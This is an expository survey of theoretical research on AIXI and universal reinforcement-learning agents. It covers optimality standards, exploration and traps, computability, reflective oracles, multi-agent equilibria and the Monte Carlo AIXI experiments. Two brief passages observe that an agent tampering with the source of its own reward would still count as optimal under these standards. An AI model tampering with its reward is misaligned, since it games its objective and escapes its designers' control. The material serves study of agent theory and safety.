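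A machine that produces a dogmatic prior can be very close to an ordinary one by the usual measure, which is the length of the translator each needs to run the other's programs. It needs a translator of at most about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits to run ordinary programs, which for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 4 bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but this can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter suggest rejecting such machines as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine.

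### Standards that lost their meaning

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy did at least as well as the first in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. But there is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment. Because one can construct such a "buddy environment" for any policy, Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

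Legg-Hutter intelligence distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. For example, one can define an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the universal prior used to measure intelligence gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. One can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a foolish policy, which brings its score close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

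A computable agent can also score almost as high as AIXI, which is incomputable. If the measure uses a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 cycles carry 99% of the weight. A finite but astronomically large table of AIXI's responses to every possible history of that length would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, even if it did nothing sensible afterwards.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both objective and non-trivial, and described AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems do not show that a typical choice of machine produces a foolish agent. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little, and they may still be right for simple machines that nobody has rigged, but a proof would have to rely on more than the universality of the prior.

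### Agents that explore more

Weak asymptotic optimality remained a meaningful standard, and Lattimore's thesis had already described an agent, BayesExp, that meets it in all computable environments. BayesExp behaves like AIXI most of the time. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it switches to the actions from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how much its beliefs would change, and the threshold falls over time.

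In the dogmatic example, staying with the current policy teaches the agent nothing. Deviating would settle the question, and the expected information is

$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\approx 0.47\text{ bits}.$$

Once the threshold is below 0.47 bits, BayesExp deviates and discovers the better reward, even though it assigns a 90% probability to losing everything. Leike and Hutter doubted that weak optimality was a good standard because BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

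In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent explores by picking one environment at random according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon (long enough to cover nearly all the reward it cares about), then picks again. With the dogmatic prior, each pick has a 10% chance of selecting the true environment, so the agent has about a 90% chance of deviating within its first 22 picks. If the threat were real, the same procedure would almost certainly lead the agent into it eventually.

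Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, whatever positive weights the prior gives them. They also proved that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its regret grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total expected reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start, so its average loss per cycle approaches zero. By the time of this work, Lattimore was at the University of Alberta and Orseau was at Google DeepMind.

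In his thesis, Leike shows that this form of Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it can keep testing false hypotheses forever, each time for a whole horizon. It can also waste reward on exploration. Suppose that one of 1,000 slot machines is known to pay 0.99, an unidentified one pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 cycles, an agent that settles for 0.99 loses 10 units of reward compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about half the machines before it finds the best one and loses about 500.

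None of these guarantees limits how long an agent can perform badly, but the group proved such limits for some smaller classes of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) studied agents that assume they are in whichever remaining environment offers the most reward. They proved asymptotic optimality for finite and compact classes, and for deterministic environments they also bounded the number of cycles in which the agent falls noticeably short of optimal. In 2013, they and Lattimore published a related bound for a finite class of $N$ arbitrary environments, where the number of bad cycles (the "sample complexity") grows only slightly faster than $N$. Little improvement is possible, since the environments could be $N$ locks with different combinations, and the agent might have to try nearly all of them. For the class of all computable environments,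 Leike and colleagues think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible.

### Inq and strong optimality

The 2011 proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only deterministic policies. Leike and Hutter still listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that achieves it by choosing some of its actions at random. If an agent explores with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$, the probability approaches zero, yet the agent still explores infinitely often.

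Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. In each cycle it considers "expeditions", plans of $m$ steps that maximise what it expects to learn. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. Inq decides afresh in every cycle whether to continue an expedition. If it committed itself to long expeditions in advance, its value would drop sharply each time one began, and it would lose strong optimality.

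The proof relies on Inq being able to learn only a finite amount over its whole life. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by making the weights of the universal prior fall slightly faster with complexity, so that the total uncertainty, or entropy, is finite. The probability of exploring must therefore approach zero. Because this probability depends on how much there is to learn, it can approach zero only if Inq has little left to learn from any expedition. Inq's predictions must by then be nearly correct for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it rarely takes, so the policy that looks best is nearly optimal.

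The guarantee requires an agent whose far-sightedness has a limit, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible otherwise. Inq may also take an extremely long time. The formula gives each step of a ten-step expedition a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing one in this way is below $10^{-30}$ per attempt, though the proof requires only that the chance be positive.

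### Curiosity and traps

Cohen was at Oxford by the time of the 2020 paper, in which he, Catt and Hutter proved that an asymptotically optimal agent, such as their own Inq, will end up either destroyed or incapacitated if no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call this condition the "No Heaven" assumption. For BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, the result holds even without it.

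The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must never stop trying any computable way of behaving in a recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has tried one such behaviour $n$ times and then avoids it for good. There is a computable environment, identical to the true one so far, in which the next attempt would bring the highest reward for ever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in all computable environments.

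If the agent keeps making attempts that carry at least a fixed risk of destruction, it will eventually be destroyed. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. The only other possibility is that opportunities for such attempts stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means. For weakly optimal agents, they proved a slightly weaker version, in which opportunities may continue but become too rare to make up any fixed share of the agent's life.

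The theorem applies to any event, harmless or harmful, and destruction is only the most striking example. It also doesn't specify when the event will happen. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump, but he never did, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Depending on its prior and its experience, AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. Orseau had identified this behaviour as a failure, but in an environment with traps it may allow AIXI to survive. However, the value of this caution depends on the prior, and the dogmatic prior makes AIXI equally cautious about harmless actions.

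Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. They proved that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee also did better than its mentor and the other agents in a small gridworld with traps.

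Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy. If its mentor always followed the policy that yields a reward of 0.3, Mentee might never learn that another yields 1. Its hypotheses must also include the mentor's true policy. Although its exploration is safe, Mentee could still enter a trap because it wrongly believed that doing so would increase its reward.

### Agents that don't plan

All the agents above share AIXI's search through possible futures. In 2023, Catt, Hutter, Veness and others proposed Self-AIXI, which does without this search. It learns a model of the environment and a model of its own behaviour. For each action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as it usually does, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Each choice improves slightly on its past behaviour, and its model of itself then learns from the improved behaviour.

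Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, argue that the 2023 proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relies on unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by making the agent act at random in a small fraction of cycles. The modified agent's shortfall from the optimal value eventually stays below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, but does not vanish, because the random actions never stop.

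Kim and Lee, who work at KAIST in South Korea and were not part of Hutter's group, also removed the model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, but every previous universal agent with an optimality proof had used a model. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its future discounted reward directly from its history and the action it is considering. It only learns how much reward followed an action many cycles later, so it adds these totals to its record at regular intervals and uses a separate predictor for each position within the interval.

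They proved that AIQI is strongly optimal up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and their theorem gives settings that achieve this. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, it is enough for AIQI to look 149 cycles ahead, round the totals to 2,000 levels, record one total every 226 cycles and act at random once in 2,000 cycles. These settings determine how close to optimal AIQI eventually gets, but not how long it takes to get there.

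The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct prediction of its own future rewards, which depend on how AIQI itself behaves. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle can satisfy this condition. Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI, unlike AIXI, can fail to be self-optimising in a class of environments where some policy is self-optimising. If AIQI learns from another agent's history, it picks the actions that worked well for that agent, which may not be the best ones for itself. Because it acts randomly at a constant rate, it will also eventually take any short sequence of fatal steps that remains available.

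### From proofs to real systems

Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, even one that makes random choices, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. No program that anybody could run therefore meets the premise of the strong incapacitation theorem, so the theorem does not predict what any actual AI system will do. Its practical use is to show designers why strong optimality is a bad guarantee to aim for. It also casts doubt on the common assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent can recover from every mistake. Algorithms designed for one kind of random noise often do only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world with them.

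The positive results are even harder to apply. A guarantee about performance in the limit allows any behaviour in the first million years, and Lattimore and Hutter admitted in 2011 that in practice people usually care about more immediate performance. The sample-complexity bounds cover finite time, but only for classes of environments far smaller than the one Hutter designed AIXI for.

The dogmatic prior result is probably the most relevant to real systems, because the argument needs only two hypotheses and one untried action. Any system that chooses actions according to its beliefs, and learns only from the results, can keep a false belief in the same way. Finding out whether a particular system does so requires experiments. A system that also learns from records of others' actions may receive the evidence that its own behaviour would never produce.

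All these standards also count reward regardless of how the agent gets it, so an agent that tampered with the source of its reward would qualify as optimal if nothing else yielded more.

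## Proofs about computability and about agents that model each other

These optimality proofs set no limit on how long an agent may compute. During his doctorate at ANU, Leike worked with Hutter on how far AIXI is from being computable, and then with two MIRI researchers on how several such agents interact. The two questions are connected because AIXI's hypotheses leave out any agent that no computer can simulate, including AIXI itself.

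### Degrees of incomputability

Problems that no program can solve differ in difficulty, and mathematicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. Level 1 contains the computable problems, for which some program always stops with the right answer. Level 2 contains those that a program could solve with the help of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish. At level 3, the oracle also determines this for programs that use the level 2 oracle, and so on.

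Level 2 problems are also called limit computable because an ordinary program can keep producing guesses that eventually approach the right answer, although nobody can tell when they are close. For the halting problem, one can guess "never finishes", run the program, and change the guess if it finishes. The guess changes at most once, but "never finishes" may still be wrong after a billion steps. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that ordinary computers cannot approach anything above this level.

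In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Solomonoff's predictor meets this requirement. To estimate the prior probability of a string, one runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight once its output begins with that string, so the estimate only rises towards the true value. A prediction of the next bit is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise and fall, but it still converges.

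AIXI is harder to compute. Leike and Hutter first proved that it is not computable, whatever universal Turing machine defines its prior. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. As in the proof that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, a computable environment could then run the same program and reward only deviation from its actions. Here, the reward for deviating is the maximum forever. AIXI gives this environment some weight, say one in a million. It learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, so the reward it expects from following that policy approaches 0 and eventually drops below a millionth of the maximum. Its expected reward for deviating is at least a millionth of the maximum, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

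Ties between actions are one of two further difficulties that place AIXI higher in the hierarchy. If two actions have exactly the same value, their ranking may keep switching forever as the estimates improve, and no finite calculation can establish that they are equal. An agent that accepts slightly less than the optimum avoids this problem, because it can keep its current choice until another looks better by a clear margin.

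The other difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts only the rewards in futures that never end, and nobody can confirm in general that a program will run forever. The definition can also make an agent prefer a smaller reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without further reward. An agent that knows this and follows the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward and also lowers AIXI's level of incomputability.

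The table shows the highest level at which each agent can lie, according to Leike and Hutter.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed error of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | Level 3 | Level 2 |

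Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable only for the original definition with discounting and for particular universal Turing machines. In that setting, the result also applies to agents that are only nearly optimal. For the other two versions of AIXI, their bounds leave open whether the exact agent is limit computable.

### What more computing power can achieve

These results support the claim that more computing power can bring a program closer to AIXI, but only in a weak sense. Under the revised definition, there is a program that, given any history, eventually settles on a nearly optimal action. The permitted error can shrink towards zero as the agent takes more steps.

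However, the program doesn't signal when it has settled on its final answer. If anyone could calculate the waiting time in advance, the nearly optimal agent would be computable. Leike and Hutter proved that for some universal Turing machines this agent is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, so in those cases the waiting time can't be calculated. Limit computability also doesn't guarantee steady improvement. The program's answer after a year may be worse than its answer after a day, and the agent has to act at some point.

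As the first row of the table shows, an agent that already knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal action in finite time, though that time may be very long. The difficulty comes from learning from a mixture of all programs, which is incomputable. Practical approximations of AIXI avoid this by considering far fewer hypotheses.

Leike's thesis also describes a limit-computable agent, based on BayesExp, that is weakly asymptotically optimal. An algorithm can therefore approximate an agent even when it does the extra exploration that this standard requires.

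### The grain of truth problem

AIXI's incomputability also causes a problem when two AIXIs interact. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a computer can simulate, and no computer can simulate an environment that contains another AIXI. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, so neither AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had studied the same situation in 1993. They considered players who repeat a known game forever, each playing the best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies. If every player's beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do (a "grain of truth"), play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, called an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. In an exact Nash equilibrium,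 no player can gain anything by doing so.

The condition is hard to satisfy because the best response to a set of strategies usually lies outside the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small exception from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Adding the new best response to the set changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again lie outside the set.

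Matching pennies shows the regress most clearly. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that knows the other's code and runs it to predict the other's choice. The first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. If the first player were instead certain to play heads, the second would play tails, and then the first should have played tails. The only stable outcome is that both choose at random with equal probability.

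### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues stopped the regress with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle with a program $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$. The oracle returns "yes" if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and "no" if the probability is less than $p$. Unlike an ordinary halting oracle, it accepts queries about programs that use the oracle itself.

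The definition avoids a paradox by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly the queried threshold $p$. Suppose $T$ queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always returned "yes" would be wrong because $T$ would always output 0, and one that always returned "no" would be wrong because $T$ would always output 1. If the oracle returns "yes" half the time, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed. No other frequency works. With "yes" 40% of the time, for example, $T$ would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle would then have to return "yes" every time.

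A program can estimate the probability that a program $T$ outputs 1 by querying the oracle repeatedly, without running $T$. If that probability is 0.3, the query with $p=1/2$ returns "no" and the query with $p=1/4$ returns "yes", so the probability lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Ten such halvings narrow the range to about one part in a thousand. If $T$ might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in a consistent way.

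The oracle also lets an agent choose between actions whose values may be tied. In matching pennies, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1}{2}$$

and queries whether this exceeds 1/2. It plays heads on "yes" and tails on "no". If the second player chose heads with probability 0.6, heads would be worth 0.6 to the first player and tails 0.4. The expression would equal 0.6, and the first player would always play heads. The second player would then always play tails, which contradicts the 0.6. If both play heads with probability 1/2, both actions are worth the same, the expression is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may return a random answer that keeps the probabilities where they are. Ties, which made AIXI harder to compute, are here what makes a consistent solution possible.

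The original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to build one. Leike and colleagues constructed one that is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible queries and assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ of them, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks these answers by running the programs for $k$ steps, then extends them to more queries, backtracking when no consistent extension exists. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the early answers eventually stop changing. Because a reflective oracle can randomize its answers, no program can use one to solve the halting problem.

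### Convergence between learning agents

Leike and colleagues used this oracle to define the class of environments that a program can produce given random bits and access to the oracle. The class includes all computable environments. It also includes the Bayesian agents that use a universal prior over this same class, and therefore environments in which such agents interact. Each agent's prior thus gives positive probability to the other agents' actual behavior, a property called a grain of truth.

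Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play badly when they do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues constructed two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it from changing its own.

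If all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, they explore enough to overcome such priors. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy approaches zero. Play therefore approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, and the agents' policies are limit computable. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and it covers only situations that arise in play, because the agents do not learn what would have happened in others. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

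Leike's co-authors, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, were at MIRI. The paper combines Fallenstein's earlier work on the oracle with the Canberra group's theory of universal agents, so it is stronger evidence of a link between the two groups than the MIRIx workshops are.

### Bayesian players in a known game

The 2016 paper stated without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supplied the proof. Cole Wyeth, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote it with Hutter, Leike (by then at Anthropic) and Taylor.

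They constructed a single strategy that serves as a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. It gives some weight to every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out, and is itself one of those strategies. Players who hold these beliefs and respond optimally to them eventually play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing nearly at random. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy that is at least as good as randomising. The players also do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed.

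Earlier work seemed to rule this out. Nachbar had proved that no set of strategies can have several natural properties at once. One of these is that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart that always picks one of its reasonably likely actions, and the set built with the oracle lacks this property. Foster and Young had shown that after a small random change to the payoffs, players are almost never exactly indifferent between actions, so they stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle has enough freedom to make the values of two actions exactly equal. This reply is sound within the theory, but the result then depends on exact ties, which seem fragile in practice.

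All the players also have to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts only itself does not face this problem. Wyeth and colleagues used the oracle to fill one gap in the 2023 work on Self-AIXI. They constructed a set of policies that contains the Self-AIXI agent, which lets it learn its own behaviour.

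### An agent inside the universe it predicts

Self-AIXI still keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Twelve of its thirteen authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. The other is Hutter, who is at Google DeepMind and is the only author from the Canberra group.

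In AIXI's model, the agent's actions go into an environment program and percepts come out. Meulemans and colleagues replace this with a "universe", a single program that produces both the actions and the percepts. The agent starts with weights over possible universes and predicts its own next action as well as the next percept. Its actions therefore become evidence. After an action $a$, the weight of each universe $\lambda$ changes according to

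$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

where $h$ is the history and $\rho$ is the weighted average over all universes. AIXI updates its beliefs only on percepts.

The difference matters when an agent meets another that resembles it. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes where its opponent is an exact copy, and 0.2 to universes where the opponent tosses a fair coin. Suppose also that its own choice is equally likely in both. Conditional on its own action, it expects

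$$\text{cooperate: } 0.8\times 3+0.2\times 1.5=2.7,\qquad \text{defect: } 0.8\times 1+0.2\times 3=1.4,$$

so it cooperates. With these payoffs it does so whenever the copy has a weight above 3/7.

This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, and since its choice does not affect the opponent's, defecting always earns more reward. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal view suits an agent outside the system it models, while an agent inside it should use all the evidence that its choices provide. Someone who thinks a choice should be judged by its effects will reject this argument, and the mathematics does not resolve the disagreement.

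They also proved that the universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment, because a universe can reuse the same program for two agents. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the instruction to reuse it takes 20, a universe with two copies has a weight of about $2^{-1020}$. Treating the agents as independent would give the same pair only $2^{-2000}$. Given the agent's own program, the prior probability of a copy in this example is still only about one in a million, so the agent would need evidence of the similarity before it cooperated.

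An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over universes does not include the agent that uses it, so the grain of truth problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues solve it both with reflective oracles and with a new device, the Reflective Universal Inductor. Programs can query this device for the universal mixture's own probabilities, including its predictions about agents that use the device. The inductor ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns outputs to them, so the inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor. The trade-off is that all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead at any time, though this number can grow.

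Agents of this kind converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. But they also proved that in general environments any set of deterministic policies can form such an equilibrium under suitable beliefs. The cause is again the dogmatic prior, and embedding may make it worse, since an agent can treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They further proved that Self-AIXI, and any other agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, can fail to become optimal under some universal priors. This disproved a conjecture Catt, Hutter and others made in 2023.

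The embedded model partly removes the separation between agent and world in Hutter's formula. A universe can include the process that produces the agent's actions and can end with the agent in it. But the reward is still a number in each percept, so the change gives the agent no reason to leave the source of its reward alone.

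## Experiments with approximations, from small games to neural networks

No computer can run the agents in these proofs, so members of the group also wrote programs that keep AIXI's design but scale down its parts enough to run on an ordinary computer. Some members later trained neural networks at DeepMind and tested them as predictors of the kind the theory describes.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

AIXI learns by averaging over all programs, and it plans by searching through all possible futures. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the averaging and the search with algorithms that run on a workstation. This produced the first practical agent derived from AIXI, and a journal published the work in 2011. Hutter, William Uther of NICTA and David Silver, then at MIT, were among the co-authors.

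For learning, they used context tree weighting (CTW), a 1995 method for predicting a sequence of bits. Each of its hypotheses is a small tree that uses the most recent bits to give a probability for the next one. One tree may ignore the past, while another uses only the last bit if it is a 1 and the last three if it is a 0. CTW averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth.

Every tree turns counts into probabilities in the same way. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed the current context so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

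$$\frac{b+\frac{1}{2}}{a+b+1}.$$

At depth 1 there are only two trees, one with no memory and one that uses the previous bit. Suppose the string is 0101, preceded by a 1. The table shows the probability each tree assigns to each bit as it arrives.

| Bit | Bit before it | Tree without memory | Tree with one bit of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
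| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Whole string | | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The tree with memory does better because a 0 has followed every 1 and a 1 has followed every 0. Both trees start with a weight of 1/2, so the mixture gives the string a probability of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{128}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{9}{64}=\tfrac{21}{256}.$$

The tree with memory supplies 18 of those 21 parts, so its weight has risen from 1/2 to 6/7 after four bits. That tree now gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is a 0, the other tree gives 1/2, and the mixture gives 11/14, or about 0.79.

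There are 5 trees at depth 2 and 458,330 at depth 5, but CTW doesn't have to list them. At each branching point, it averages two options with equal weight: stopping there or looking one bit further back. The computation per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. Each extra branch lowers a tree's starting weight, much as each extra bit lowers a program's weight under the universal prior. Veness and colleagues looked back as far as 96 bits. Their trees use the agent's actions as context without predicting them, and each bit of the observation and reward has its own tree.

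The planner has to avoid the full search in Hutter's formula. In the largest game tested, the agent had 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, so looking two steps ahead would mean considering about 69 billion combinations, even ignoring differences in reward. Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go, samples possible futures instead. Each simulation plays out one future in the learned model, records the total reward, and updates the average for every action along the way. After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average.

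Inside the search, the next action to try is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is the average reward found so far for action $a$ after history $h$, rescaled by the number of steps $m$ and the range of possible rewards. The second is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, where $T$ counts the visits. With $C=1$, an action with an average of 0.6 after 90 trials scores 0.83, and one with an average of 0.5 after 10 trials scores 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. Over time, the search spends more of its trials on promising futures but never permanently abandons the others.

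### Scores and the experience they took

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. They didn't give it the rules, and its only input was bits. The agent first learned while taking many random actions. They then switched off exploration and averaged its reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources it needed to play optimally or close to it.

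| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
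| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5 after one listen but about 6.7 after two that agree, so the agent does better by gathering information first. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up.

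The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors whenever the opponent's move is random. Scissors wins, draws and loses equally often, but each loss is to rock, so paper is sure to win the next round. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, and the agent achieved exactly that.

When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only the first action and then plays at random, the score fell to 0.20 in this game and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger. Scores hardly changed on the other six problems. They concluded that learning an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of their tests.

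Kuhn poker uses only three cards, but players can still bluff. Against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, the agent could earn at most 1/18 of a chip per round, and it reached that level. It needed five million cycles to learn the game, which a person can learn in minutes.

Pac-Man was far harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could sense only the walls next to it, whether a ghost or food was in direct line of sight, whether food was close enough to smell, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is unclear how close the agent came to optimal play.

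The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all the small problems where those algorithms could run. This is good evidence that one program can learn several unrelated tasks with modest adjustments. But Veness and colleagues set the memory length, planning depth and exploration rate for each problem, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

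The program departs furthest from AIXI in how it explores. It plans only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most of the benefit of new information to appear, so Veness and colleagues added random actions. In Pac-Man, it still chose about 37% of its actions at random after 100,000 cycles.

### Searching for a compact summary

An agent that looks back over a fixed window of 96 bits misses an important event 200 bits ago, and many of the bits it does use may be irrelevant. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Hutter had proposed searching instead for a function $\Phi$ that reduces the whole history to a small state. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, for example, the current board is a sufficient summary of the history.

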